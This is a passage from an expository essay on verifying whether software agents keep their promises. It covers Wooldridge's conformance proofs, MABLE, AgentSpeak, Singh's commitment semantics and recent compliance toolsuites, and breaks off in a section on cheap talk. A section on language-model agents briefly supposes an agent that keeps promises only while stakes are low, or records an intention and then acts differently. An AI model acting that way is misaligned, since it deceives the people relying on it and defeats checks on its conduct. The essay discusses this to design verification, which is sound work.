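5: goto 5
```

The variable *x* represents the time. It starts at 0, and *x* = 2 is noon. The action "deliver" hands over the file and leaves *x* unchanged. The table gives the value of *x* just before each line runs, for this program and for a version with line 2 changed to x := x + 2.

| Line about to run | *x* in the original | *x* with line 2 changed |
|---|---|---|
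| 1: commit | 0 | 0 |
| 2: increase *x* | 0 | 0 |
| 3: deliver | 1 | 2 |
| 4: increase *x* | 1 | 2 |
| 5: loop | 2 | 3 |

To check the original program, a checker can reason as follows.

1. The program sends "commit" in only one local state, at line 1 with *x* = 0.
2. The other agents may be in any state at that moment, but nothing they do affects the values in this program or the order of its lines.
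3. From every global state that the program cannot tell apart from the present one, it therefore reaches line 3 with *x* = 1 and delivers. Up to that point, *x* has never been 2.
4. So the program knows that it will deliver before *x* = 2, and its "commit" conforms.

With line 2 changed, the third step fails because *x* is already 2 when the program reaches the delivery. The program still delivers the file and sends the same message, but it no longer conforms.

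A program can fail this test even if every delivery that anyone has observed was on time. Suppose instead that line 2 stores in *x* a number that the receiver sends, and that the file goes out on time if the number is 1 and late if it is 2. The program is in the same state at line 1 in both cases, so it does not know that it will be on time. The "commit" conforms only if the checker can also read the receiver's program and prove that it always sends 1.

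Even the original program conforms only under some assumptions about the system it runs in. In Wooldridge's language, a sender stops until the receiver accepts the message, so a receiver that never accepts the "commit" would leave the program stuck at line 1. Wooldridge rules this out by making acceptance an axiom of the system. The program must also get a turn to run. Wooldridge defines a run as any infinite sequence of permitted steps, which includes runs in which some other program takes every step after the "commit". A checker has to exclude these runs by assuming that the scheduler is fair.

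The example uses a variable that the program itself controls because a real clock would make the proof harder. If a separate program kept the time, the clock could reach noon while the sender was still waiting to run line 3. A proof about a real deadline therefore needs limits on how long each step can take.

A checker also can't automate the proof for every program. Variables in Wooldridge's model hold natural numbers of any size, so a programmer could put an arbitrary computation between the "commit" and the delivery. The program would then deliver only if the computation ended, and deciding whether an arbitrary computation ends is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. Wooldridge's method still allows proofs for particular programs, and a programmer who wants to pass the check can write code whose behavior is easy to prove.

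### Guaranteed behaviour in place of intention

The method catches a sender that stalls to keep its customer from going elsewhere. If the sender's program contains no code that delivers the file, no proof can show that it will deliver before noon, and the "commit" fails the check. The checker can also finish before the "commit" is sent. If the code is correct and the assumptions hold, the receiver has grounds at nine o'clock to rely on a delivery that hasn't happened yet.

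Wooldridge gets this result by changing what an agent claims in its message. His logic has symbols for knowledge and time but none for intention, so an agent that uses it cannot say "I intend to deliver". The closest statement it can make is "I will deliver". A conforming program never breaks such a promise, so the language has no rule for broken promises.

An agent can conform to the semantics of a message without having the intention it claims, or have the intention without conforming. A script that sends a file at 11:50 every morning can conform to "commit" without any planning or goal. So can a program whose author meant to cheat the customer but made a mistake, so that the file is sent anyway. Conversely, an honest agent may have a carefully made plan but an unreliable network. If the checker's model includes network failures, the agent does not know that it will deliver, so its "commit"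 violates the semantics even though it intends everything it says. The agent could instead send an "inform" saying that either the file will arrive by noon or the network will fail. It can know that, but a customer may find it less reassuring.

This is a good trade for many receivers, who want the file and have little interest in the sender's reasons. It is less useful to an auditor investigating a failure. If a program passed the check and the file is still missing, one of the assumptions was false. Perhaps the hardware failed, or the program that ran was not the one the checker read. The proof doesn't show which assumption was false, so the auditor must again look for evidence about the sender.

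Checking an agent's program requires far more access than a receiver in an open market has. The checker needs the sender's code, a precise account of the programming language, and either the code of the other agents or safe assumptions about them. It also needs evidence that the sender is running that code. A signature on the message does not show this, because whoever holds the key can sign messages from any program.

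### MABLE

Wooldridge later kept beliefs and intentions by building them into the programming language. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) presented MABLE, a language that resembles C but gives each agent data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions, stored as nested sets of facts. To check whether agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes *a* = 10, the system finds the part of agent 2's beliefs that represents agent 1's beliefs and looks for *a* = 10 there.

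A developer defines the meaning of the message types in a separate file, with a precondition and a postcondition for each. One could define a version of FIPA's "agree" like this:

```
i:agree(j, phi)
(intend i phi)
(believe j (intend i phi))
```

The second line is the precondition, that the sender *i* intends phi (for example, that the file has arrived). The third is the postcondition, that the receiver *j* believes that *i* intends phi. MABLE enforces preconditions while the program runs by pausing an agent that tries to send a message until it believes the precondition is true. An agent that never believes it intends phi would therefore never send the "agree". A developer who wants to detect violations rather than prevent them can set the precondition to "true", so that the message is sent immediately, and write the sincerity condition as a claim for the system to test.

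MABLE tests such claims by model checking, in which a tool explores every state a finite system can reach and either confirms the claim or finds a run that violates it. The MABLE compiler translates the agents and the claims into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) had already applied a variant of MABLE to the conformance problem, and Wooldridge and colleagues believed their work was the first to use model checking for it.

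Because the systems are finite, the halting problem does not arise, but this restriction also means that a MABLE agent cannot take outside input while it runs. The developer has to write another agent to represent the environment. The number of states also grows very fast with the number of agents. Ten agents with a hundred local states each can have up to 10²⁰ joint states. The designers decided against an object-oriented language like Java because the resulting models would almost certainly have been too large to check.

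Wooldridge and colleagues wanted to use an existing logic of belief, desire and intention, but found no systematic way to connect the models of such logics with implemented systems. They call this the problem of computational grounding. MABLE solves it by stipulating that an agent intends whatever its set of intentions contains. But a MABLE programmer can add a fact to an agent's mental state with a single statement, "assert", and the intentions matter mainly when the agent communicates. A stalling agent could assert the intention to deliver, send its "agree" and stop, even if its program had no code for delivering anything. A model checker would correctly confirm that the intention was in the agent's set of intentions whenever it agreed.

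The developer can close part of the gap by adding a second claim, that every "agree" eventually leads to a delivery. SPIN would then find the run in which the agent agrees and stops. But this second claim serves the same purpose as Wooldridge's "commit", and would serve it equally well if the agent had no set of intentions.

### Plans that produce the act

Intention and action are more closely connected in AgentSpeak, an agent language for which Vieira and colleagues defined the effects of messages in a 2007 paper. An AgentSpeak agent has a set of beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a context in which it applies, and a body of steps. The agent acts by adopting plans and executing their steps, which can include sending messages.

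Suppose an agent responds to a request for a file by adopting a plan with two steps. It first tells the client that the file will arrive by noon, then pursues the goal of delivering it. While the agent is sending the message, the second step is still in its plan, where an auditor with access to the running program can read it. A stalling agent's plan might end with the message. The two agents send identical messages, but their states at that moment differ in the part of the program that would produce the delivery.

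Access to an agent's program and state helps with all the claims an auditor might want to test. If the network is down and no delivery plan has a context that fits, the agent fails to deliver the file, but its state shows that it had adopted the goal. If a backup job copies the file first, a trace of executed plans will show that the delivery did not come from the agent's plan. An auditor could also remove the second step and run the agent again to test whether that step caused the outcome, which is difficult to do in most systems.

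The semantics does not require senders to be honest. Vieira and colleagues set out to describe how an agent processes the messages it receives, which they thought earlier work had neglected. What an agent sends depends on its programmer's plans, and a programmer can write a plan that makes the agent lie. Sincerity therefore has to be checked separately for each agent. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues provide a way to do this in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. They automatically translate AgentSpeak programs into either SPIN's input language or Java, then use a model checker to test claims about the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions.

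Vieira and colleagues suggest that designers of other agent languages could use the same ideas. But an AgentSpeak agent that gets a message from a stranger cannot infer that the stranger has plans of this kind, or any plans.

### What carries over to language models

A language model is also a program, and whoever holds its weights, the numbers set in training, can read all of them. Wooldridge's definition of knowledge therefore applies to it. The local state of an agent that runs on a model consists of the weights, the text the model has received and produced so far, and the state of the surrounding software. The agent knows that it will deliver the file if it delivers it in every situation compatible with this local state.

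Hardly any such agent would pass. Operators usually let a model choose each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly at random, so an agent starting from the same text may deliver the file one time and fail to deliver it the next. Its later behaviour also depends on whatever messages arrive before noon. Even without randomness, a checker could not examine every possible text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

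A weaker requirement is that the agent deliver with a probability of at least 99 percent. About 300 trials without a failure would support that figure at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But this is a statistical estimate, not a proof, and it holds only if the trials resemble the situation in which the agent will be relied on. An agent that keeps its promises only while the stakes are low could pass all 300 trials and still break a promise when the stakes are high.

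The approach of MABLE and AgentSpeak requires an identifiable place in the program for intentions, and a model's weights have no such labels. A builder could tell the model to write its intentions in a separate field and check every message against that field, instead of searching the model's internal activity for an intention. If the model fills in the field but can then act differently, the field has the same weakness as an intention in MABLE. If the surrounding software carries out only what is in the field, the field works more like an AgentSpeak plan, because it produces the action.

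Proof is most promising for the software surrounding the model, which is ordinary code. Suppose this software sends a "commit" only after scheduling the delivery, and ignores any later instruction from the model to cancel. A checker could then prove that delivery follows the message, under the usual assumptions about networks and hardware, without knowing anything about the model. The proof would cover the whole agent, and would hold even if the model tried to cancel, whether or not it had a good reason.

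### Testing the conversation for contradictions

In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) propose checking what an agent says instead of how it works. They presented the idea in a track for speculative papers at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. They argue that agents built on language models invent facts, contradict themselves, and contain no explicit beliefs, commitments or intentions for a verifier to examine. Their verifier works from the conversation alone, either by questioning the agent or by observing the agent's conversation with a person.

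The method treats a conversation as a sequence of moves. One agent opens a topic, the agents make assertions about it, and then they close. Each assertion has a set of supporting statements and a conclusion, and the verifier translates it into a rule that leads from the support to the conclusion. All the rules from the conversation form a set Σ_D. The verifier adds a set Σ_P with the rules of the protocol and a set Σ_V with the properties that the agent should have. The agent passes if no contradiction follows from the three sets together:

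Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

In an example from Nieves and colleagues, the agent asserts that *q* follows from *p* and that *r* follows from *q*, but the required property is that *r* must not follow from *p*. In classical logic, the verifier could express this property by adding that *p* is true and *r* is false. The agent's two rules then imply that *r* is true, which is a contradiction, so the agent fails. They note that a contradiction can come from an illegal move, incoherent assertions, a violated property, or a property that the verifier specified badly. Their example accidentally contains an illegal move. Their definition requires as many closing moves as participants, but this conversation between two agents has only one, so a strict check would have rejected it before evaluating the assertions about *p* and *q*.

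The proposal includes no experiments. It also leaves open how to translate a model's text reliably into logic, which is a large gap. If the translation wrongly treats "I should be able to send it by noon" as a promise, the verifier will find contradictions that are not in the agent's messages. The method also examines one conversation at a time, whereas formal verification normally covers everything a system could do. Nieves and colleagues want future tools to explore all the conversations that could arise, but those tools would need some limit on what the model can say next.

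A perfect translation would still not detect a lie. Suppose that an agent has no plan to send the file and makes two assertions:

1. "The file is in my queue, so you will have it by noon." (queued → delivered)
2. "You will have it by noon, so you need no other supplier." (delivered → no other supplier)

The two rules are consistent with each other and with any reasonable protocol. The agent would also satisfy a required property such as never both promising and denying a delivery. An honest agent could make the same two assertions, and the verifier would derive the same rules from them. The verdict depends only on those rules, so it must be the same for both agents.

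An honest agent may even do worse than the lying one. If it says at nine that the file will arrive by noon, and at eleven that the network is down and the file will be late, its statements contradict each other. Nieves and colleagues recognise that speakers withdraw commitments during a conversation, but they define Σ_D as the union of the rules from all the moves, so a withdrawn statement stays in the set. A verifier could avoid this by recording when the agent made each statement and whether it later withdrew it, but the lying agent, which never corrects itself, would still pass.

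The liar may still pass the check once the file is overdue. If the verifier adds the fact that nothing arrived by noon, it can conclude that the file was not in the queue, without any contradiction, because the translation of the first assertion is only a rule. To find a contradiction, the verifier needs something more, such as a log that shows the file in the queue, or a translation that records the promise itself as a plain statement that the file will arrive. It would then have found a false statement, which it could also have found by comparing the promise with the delivery record.

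## A purchase defined by public commitments

Singh's social semantics rests on comparing a promise with what happened next. A promise creates a commitment from one agent to another, and anyone who can observe the relevant events can judge whether the sender has kept it, without access to the sender's program or a theory of its mind.

Singh distinguishes these social commitments from the older sense of "commitment" in artificial intelligence, in which a single agent commits itself to a belief or a course of action. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals are commitments in the older sense. An agent can drop a persistent goal without wronging anyone, but breaking a social commitment lets down a particular creditor.

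### The life cycle of a debt

Chopra and colleagues define a commitment by a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent and a consequent. The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. Suppose that the agent that wants the file now has to buy it, and promises the seller 5 dollars within three days of delivery. The commitment is

C(buyer, seller, file delivered, 5 dollars paid within three days of delivery)

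The buyer owes nothing until the seller delivers, so the buyer cannot break its promise if the seller never delivers. Delivery detaches the commitment, which means the buyer then owes the money unconditionally.

Venkatraman and Singh define six operations on commitments in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, and the table adds a seventh, detachment. They also name a third party, the context, which is the system or organisation where the two agents deal with each other (here, a marketplace).

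| Step | Who takes it | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The buyer sends its promise |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | The seller delivers the file |
| Discharge | Debtor | The buyer pays |
| Cancel | Debtor | The buyer withdraws its promise |
| Release | Creditor or context | The seller waives the payment |
| Delegate | Debtor or context | The buyer passes the debt to a payment service |
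| Assign | Creditor or context | The seller transfers its claim to a debt collector |

A cancel message normally ends the commitment, so a buyer that cancelled on the third day would never be identified as a defaulter. Venkatraman and Singh handle this with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. A protocol's metacommitments determine whether a debtor may cancel and what it owes instead. For example, the marketplace might let buyers cancel only before delivery, for a fee of 1 dollar.

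A buyer that delegates its debt has to tell both the payment service and the seller. From then on, the service is the debtor, and a missed payment is the service's breach. The message pattern for delegation has no step in which the service accepts, so without a further rule a buyer could pass its debts to a stranger.

### Three logs of the same purchase

Suppose the buyer has until midnight at the end of the third day after delivery. Here are three logs of how the purchase might go.

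| Date | First log | Second log | Third log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Buyer promises to pay | Buyer promises to pay | Buyer promises to pay |
| 3 March | Seller delivers the file | Seller delivers the file | Seller delivers the file |
| 5 March | Buyer pays 5 dollars; log ends | No entry; log ends | No entry |
| 7 March | | | No entry; log ends |
| Status | Met | Pending | Broken |

The second and third logs contain the same two events and differ only in whether they extend past the deadline, midnight on 6 March. This makes "broken" harder to establish than "met". One genuine record of the payment is enough to show that the buyer paid, even if other entries are missing. To show that the buyer did not pay, the checker needs a reason to believe that the log would have included any payment.

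If the buyer had promised only to pay "eventually", the third log would be pending too. However long it ran without a payment, one could still come later, so no finite log could show that the buyer had broken its promise. A promise never to share the file has the opposite problem, because a finite log could show that the buyer had broken it but not that the buyer had kept it for good. With a deadline, a complete log shows whether the buyer kept its promise.

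Singh's 1999 definition of a promise uses the weaker wording. Its main clause is C(*x*, *y*, RF*p*), where F means "eventually" and R selects the course that events really take. But his language can also express a deadline. Let "late" become true at midnight on 6 March. The buyer can then commit to

R(¬late U paid)

U is an "until" that requires its second part to come true, so the formula means that the payment will arrive and will not be late.

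Venkatraman and Singh also use "eventually" in their main example, a fish auction, and check the auction's commitments against a finite record of messages. Under their definitions, "eventually paid" is false until the record contains a payment. The check would therefore give the same negative result on the second and third logs, and an observer would need to know separately that the exchange was over before calling that result a breach.

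A log also covers only one run of the system. Venkatraman and Singh point out that a breach proves that the agents as built do not always follow the protocol, but a clean run does not prove that they do, because an agent may behave differently in other circumstances. Wooldridge's proofs cover every run but require the program, whereas a log can be checked even when the vendor treats the program as a trade secret.

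### What a partial observer needs

In a distributed system, no agent automatically sees every message. Venkatraman and Singh wanted to avoid routing all traffic through a central authority, so each of their observers works only from the messages it has sent or received. Every message carries a vector clock, a list with one counter for each agent, which the observer uses to put the messages in order. An agent adds 1 to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message. When it receives one, it also raises each of its other counters to the value in the message if that value is higher.

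In the purchase, with the buyer's counter first, the clocks develop as follows:

1. The buyer sends its promise with the clock [1, 0].
2. The seller receives it and moves to [1, 1], then delivers the file with the clock [1, 2].
3. The buyer receives the file and moves to [2, 2], then pays with the clock [3, 2].

The payment carried [3, 2] and the delivery carried [1, 2]. None of the payment's counters is lower than the delivery's and one is higher, so the payment came after the delivery. If the buyer had paid before the file arrived, the payment would have carried [2, 0]. Its first counter would have been higher than the delivery's and its second lower, so the observer could not have told which event came first.

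Venkatraman and Singh call this order "potential causality". The clocks show that news of the delivery could have reached the buyer before it paid, but not that the delivery led to the payment. Nobody can establish that without knowing how the agent works inside. The clocks do not measure elapsed time either. The payment carries [3, 2] whether the buyer waited an hour or a year, so a checker also needs dates from a trusted clock to enforce a three-day limit.

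The seller is well placed to judge the buyer because Venkatraman and Singh designed the message patterns so that the creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the message that resolves it. They prove that an observer who sees all the commitments mentioned in a rule reaches the same verdict from its own messages as it would from a complete record. An outside auditor may not see all of these messages. If it reads only the buyer's messages to the seller, it will miss a reply such as "keep your money" and wrongly report a breach. To call the commitment broken, the auditor needs evidence of the promise, the delivery and the date, and access to every channel through which a payment, release or other resolution could have come.

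The fish auction shows how an observer can be unable to tell whether somebody else has met an obligation to it. The auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers yes or no. If exactly one says yes, the auctioneer must sell to that bidder. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says yes and raises it if several do. A bidder who says yes and gets no fish can't tell whether the auctioneer cheated or another bidder also said yes, but the auctioneer can tell at once if a winning bidder backs out. The bidders can find out whether the auctioneer cheated by pooling their messages. In a market where everyone shouts, anyone within earshot has already heard every message.

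These results assume that messages arrive reliably and that agents do not forge timestamps. Both assumptions are doubtful in a dispute over money. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a seller that has shipped its goods and is waiting for payment. The seller cannot tell whether the buyer has paid and the network has delayed the message, or the buyer has not paid. A transport layer that resends lost data does not help if the buyer never sent any.

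The buyer's log might then contain a payment on 5 March while the seller's contains none, so the commitment would be met according to the buyer's log and broken according to the seller's. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, likewise assume that each participant keeps its own local version of the shared state. Singh and Chopra (2009) distinguish agreement between such versions, which they call alignment, from compliance. The buyer and seller need alignment before they can settle who complied. They could start by agreeing on whether a payment counts as made when the money leaves the buyer's account or when it reaches the seller's.

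### Answerable for being sincere

Singh took the structure of his semantics from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that every communication claims to be true, to be sincere, and to be one the speaker is justified in making. A listener can challenge any of these claims. Singh turned them into the three commitments in his definition of a promise, including a commitment to having the intention.

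Singh writes that a speaker who tells someone something is "also committed to being sincere". In his account, the speaker claims to be sincere even when the claim is false, which is why others can question it. The buyer's promise therefore makes the buyer answerable to the seller for intending to pay, much as Searle's speaker takes responsibility for having an intention. The promise gives the seller no evidence that the intention exists.

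To test the claim, the seller would have to infer the intention from the buyer's other messages and actions. Suppose the buyer tells a different supplier on 2 March that it will have no money until April. This is evidence that it did not mean to pay for the file on time, but it may have lied to the other supplier to get better terms. The seller could decide between these explanations only by assuming a lot about how the buyer works, so Singh intended protocol designers to rely on the other two parts of the meaning.

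The commitment to sincerity could still matter if better evidence turned up later. If an investigator obtained the buyer's private plan and it read "promise, then never pay", the seller could complain of a breach even if the 5 dollars had arrived. However, the formula requires only that the buyer intend the payment to happen eventually, so a buyer that means to pay in ten years is sincere. A promise with a deadline would need the deadline in both clauses.

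### Messages that count as promises

A commitment needs a rule that connects it to a message. In Singh's example of an online shop, pressing "submit" counts as authorising a credit card charge, whatever the customer believes or intends. In *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*, Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti build a library of message types on such rules, which they take from Searle's later work on social institutions. Their institutions consist of definitions, conventions, authorisations and norms. A message counts as a promise if a convention links that type of message to promising and the sender has the authority to promise.

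Fornara and colleagues keep many of FIPA's message names but change what the messages do. The seller's request for payment creates an "unset" commitment with the buyer as debtor. (The printed formula lists the sender as debtor, but the text makes clear that they mean the receiver.) The buyer can refuse, which cancels the commitment, or agree, which makes it "pending". Under FIPA, "agree" reports an intention, and an agent that agrees and later fails to act may have done nothing wrong. Here "agree" commits the buyer to pay, and its definition does not mention the buyer's intentions. They also add a "promise" message, which creates a pending commitment in one step.

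The content of a commitment is a statement about an interval of time, and the statement can be undefined, true or false. The buyer's interval begins at delivery and ends three days later. "The buyer pays 5 dollars" is undefined at first, becomes true if the buyer pays, and becomes false if the interval ends without a payment. When the statement becomes true or false, the commitment changes from pending to fulfilled or violated without a further message. Once the commitment is pending, the buyer, as debtor, has no authority to cancel it, so the debt stands even if the buyer announces that it is backing out. The seller can cancel the commitment until it is fulfilled or violated.

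The difference between authority and permission affects what a seller can rely on. Suppose the marketplace wants to keep a buyer from spending more than 100 dollars. If the buyer lacks the authority to promise more, its promise of 200 dollars does not count, and the seller has no claim. If a norm merely forbids the purchase, the promise counts, the buyer owes 200 dollars, and the marketplace may also penalize the buyer. A seller that checks only the signature on the message cannot tell which case applies. The signature does confirm who sent the message, which Fornara and colleagues rely on the transport system to guarantee.

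Norms can also create commitments that nobody announced. In an example from Fornara and colleagues, a norm commits an auctioneer to open the auction within a fixed time once the starting time has come and at least two participants are present. A marketplace could adopt a similar norm that every delivery commits the buyer to pay within three days. The buyer would owe the money without having sent a promise, so there would be no stated intention to verify.

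The library leaves out some of what a real purchase involves. Fornara and colleagues did not have a type of commitment that depends on the creditor's acceptance, so they could not define FIPA's messages for making and accepting proposals. They also could not define "confirm", which depends on the receiver being uncertain. Agents that use the library can record a debt of 5 dollars but have no messages for negotiating the price.

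### The cheat who pays and the honest buyer who does not

Suppose two buyers make the same promise. The first never means to pay, but a standing order that its programmer forgot to delete sends the seller 5 dollars on 5 March. The second means to pay and sets the money aside, but its bank's computers are down from 4 to 8 March. Under the definitions of Fornara and colleagues, the first buyer has fulfilled its commitment and the second has violated its own.

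Singh's full semantics of 1999 gives a more balanced result. The first buyer keeps its commitment to pay but breaks its commitment to having the intention, while the second has the intention but does not pay. In practice the two semantics give the same result, because the seller can demonstrate only the honest buyer's failure to pay.

This is how the method should settle the debt. The first seller has its money and the second is 5 dollars short, whatever either buyer intended. If good intentions excused a buyer, every defaulter would have a reason to claim them, and the question that nobody could answer under FIPA would return. Strict liability also gives an honest buyer a reason to be careful, for example by paying on the first day or keeping an account at a second bank.

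The record is less useful to a seller deciding whom to trade with next. Going by the record, the seller would choose the cheat, whose standing order may run out next month, over a buyer that will probably pay as soon as its bank recovers. An auditor using it to exclude dishonest agents would also exclude the wrong one. A longer record would help if the cheat eventually missed a payment, but it would not reveal a buyer that reliably pays small debts in order to default on a large one.

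Designers can repair part of this without referring to intentions by making certain public facts count as excuses in the protocol. In Venkatraman and Singh's auction, a bidder does not have to pay if the fish are bad, and the context can release the auctioneer from its price when demand is high. The marketplace could extend the deadline by the length of any outage that a bank confirms. The outage lasted five days, so the second buyer would have until the end of 11 March. But designers can only write excuses for events that they thought of and that somebody can certify. A cheat that happened to use the same bank would also get the extension.

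In the collection by Chopra and colleagues, Jamal Bentahar objects to fellow contributor Pınar Yolum's view that agents are compliant if they have no open commitments. He argues that an agent can resolve its commitments through unauthorised actions, or violate rules it never committed to. A buyer that pays its 5 dollars from someone else's account no longer owes the seller anything, but few marketplaces would call it compliant. The norms of Fornara and colleagues could handle this case by creating a further commitment not to use other people's money, which a checker would have to monitor separately.

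Establishing that an agent breached a commitment does not by itself recover any money. Amit Chopra regards the consequences of a breach as a separate matter. An institution may sanction the agent, warn it or do nothing, but it needs the commitment to determine that there was a breach. Frank Dignum wants the reaction to a breach to be part of the social context that gives a commitment its force, and he also expects an agent to have some internal preference for keeping its commitments. Fornara and Colombetti hold that forcing autonomous agents to comply is impossible and undesirable, but that an institution can induce them to comply through sanctions or by publicizing their reputations.

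According to Venkatraman and Singh, a wronged agent can ask the offender to honour the rules, report the case to the context, or warn other agents. The context may require certified logs before it penalises anyone, since otherwise a seller could delete a payment from its own records and demand another. Penalties and warnings also work only if the offender stays under the same name. A buyer that can open a new account for free loses little from a bad reputation, unless the marketplace has taken a deposit.

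The penalty for a breach has to be larger when sellers can prove breaches less often. Suppose they can prove half of all breaches and a buyer cares only about its expected costs. A buyer that defaults keeps 5 dollars, so the penalty deters it only if its total payment when caught, including the debt, exceeds 10 dollars. With a lower penalty, the promise would not be worth relying on, even if breach were defined perfectly clearly.

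Agents can still be built with beliefs and intentions. Singh's 1999 paper allows that mental concepts may suit the construction of agents, but objects to them as the only basis of communication. Bentahar wants to go further by bringing the agents' reasoning about what to say into the study of communication. Singh replies that this would repeat the confusion of public and private matters that led to the problems with KQML and FIPA. The builder of an honest buyer will probably want it to do what Bratman's planner does. When the file arrives, the buyer should form intentions to pay by 6 March, keep 5 dollars free, and turn down purchases that would use up the money. These intentions help the buyer keep its word, but the seller can tell whether the payment came without inspecting them.

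### What the current tools verify

The 2025 toolsuite from Chopra and colleagues divides the work among several programs. It is based on the information protocol, which lists the messages that agents may exchange and, for each message, the information the sender must already have and the information the message creates. In their example, which is also a purchase, the buyer's request creates an order number and names an item. The seller's shipment and the buyer's payment each require the order number and the item. The shipment creates a "status", and the payment creates an entry called "paid". Neither depends on the other, so they can happen in either order or at the same time.

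A program called Tango checks the protocol before anyone builds an agent. It tests whether the same piece of information could ever get two values, which would make the protocol unsafe, and whether the exchange can still finish whatever happens. The purchase has 12 complete sequences of sending and receiving, which Tango reduces to one representative case. In a faulty version, the shipment also creates "paid", and nothing creates "status". Tango reports that both agents could set "paid" and that the exchange can never finish. The first check is especially useful to an auditor, because two conflicting values of "paid" for one order would make the log useless as evidence.

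But Tango verifies only that the exchange can finish. A buyer that never pays has not sent a forbidden message. The same is true of agents built with Kiko, another program in the suite. Kiko offers an agent's code only the messages that it may send at that moment and checks them again before sending. In the sample code, a buyer goes through its orders at 17:00 each day and, for each one that has shipped, sends a payment message with 10 in the "paid" field. The protocol guarantees that this message is well formed and belongs to a real order, but whether 10 dollars moved between two accounts depends on systems that the protocol does not describe.

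A program called Mandrake can send reminders for a seller that is still waiting, for example once a day until the payment arrives or it has sent five. A reminder may prompt an honest buyer whose message went missing. Five unanswered reminders make an innocent explanation less likely but do not rule it out, since a network fault that lost the buyer's message could also have stopped the reminders.

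Of the tools available, Cupid comes closest to classifying the three logs. A designer uses it to define what messages mean in terms of commitments, and its compiler translates the definitions into queries on a database of messages. For the file purchase, a query could list every order that was delivered more than three days ago and has no payment. The answers are only as complete as the database. Azorus makes these queries available to agents written in Jason, a variant of AgentSpeak in which agents have beliefs, goals and plans. A buyer agent can then look up what it owes and act on it. Chopra and colleagues rate Cupid as a beta version and Azorus as an alpha.

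*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) applies commitments to agents that run on language models. The agents share a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, and communicate by sending operations on this graph instead of ordinary sentences. For example, to find a repair procedure for a bearing, one agent asks another to start at the entry for that exact part and follow the links marked "addressed by". The agents sign their messages, and a log records each operation and its result.

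Each of the seven message types creates a commitment, and Ben Khaled and Monticolo specify a check for four of them. An agent that informs another of a result commits itself to the claim that the result is in the graph, and the receiver can verify this by running the operation again. They give no check for "propose", which presupposes that the sender believes the operation is relevant and so reintroduces a small mentalist condition. "Confirm", which commits the sender to having verified an earlier result, has no check either. Another agent can repeat the operation and find that the result is correct, but this does not show that the sender verified it.

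The system correctly answered 90 percent of 500 synthetic questions about industrial maintenance, against 67 percent for agents that exchanged free text, and the share of claims without support in the graph fell from 23 to 2 percent. It correctly diagnosed 18 of 21 real cases, against 11. An auditor could verify every reasoning step from the logs, compared with 42 percent of steps for free text, although a single agent working alone also reached 100 percent. The experiments measured correct answers and traceable reasoning but did not test whether agents keep promises.

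Repeating an operation also checks a result only against the graph, which may be wrong. When Ben Khaled and Monticolo built theirs, three technicians corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing links. If the buyer and the seller shared such a graph, either could confirm that it contained a link marking the file as paid for, but they would still need a bank record to confirm the payment. None of the seven message types is a promise to act outside the graph by a given date, so the buyer could not make its original commitment in this language.

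## Whether a costless promise is evidence in a stag hunt

The buyer who promised 5 dollars created a debt, and the marketplace could penalise a default. Many messages between agents create no debt. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines them as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. The receiver can't read the sender's program or report a breach, but it may know what the sender stands to gain, and can consider what a sender with those interests would say.

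In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows her own ability, and a company has to give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she and the company both want her in the demanding job only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

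Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed the cases in between, where the sender wants to exaggerate only somewhat. Suppose that ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that Sally wants the company to think her 0.1 better than she is. She cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the company would subtract 0.1 and she would add another 0.1 to compensate. But she can credibly say "low" or "high" if both sides understand "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above it. The company then takes her ability to be the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the company to believe 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 she prefers "low", because "high" would exaggerate more than she wants, and above 0.3 she prefers "high". Such messages have to be coarser when the two sides' interests are further apart.

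Even so, every game of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, knowing this, talks at random. (An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

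### Aumann's stag hunt

Sally's ability was settled before she spoke, but a sender who announces an intention can still change it, and the announcement may give her a reason to. Robert Aumann examined this case in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope, each choose what to hunt without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch hares alone. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

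| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The first is better for both hunters but riskier. If Calliope thinks that Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, her expected payoffs are

stag: 9*p*

hare: 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*

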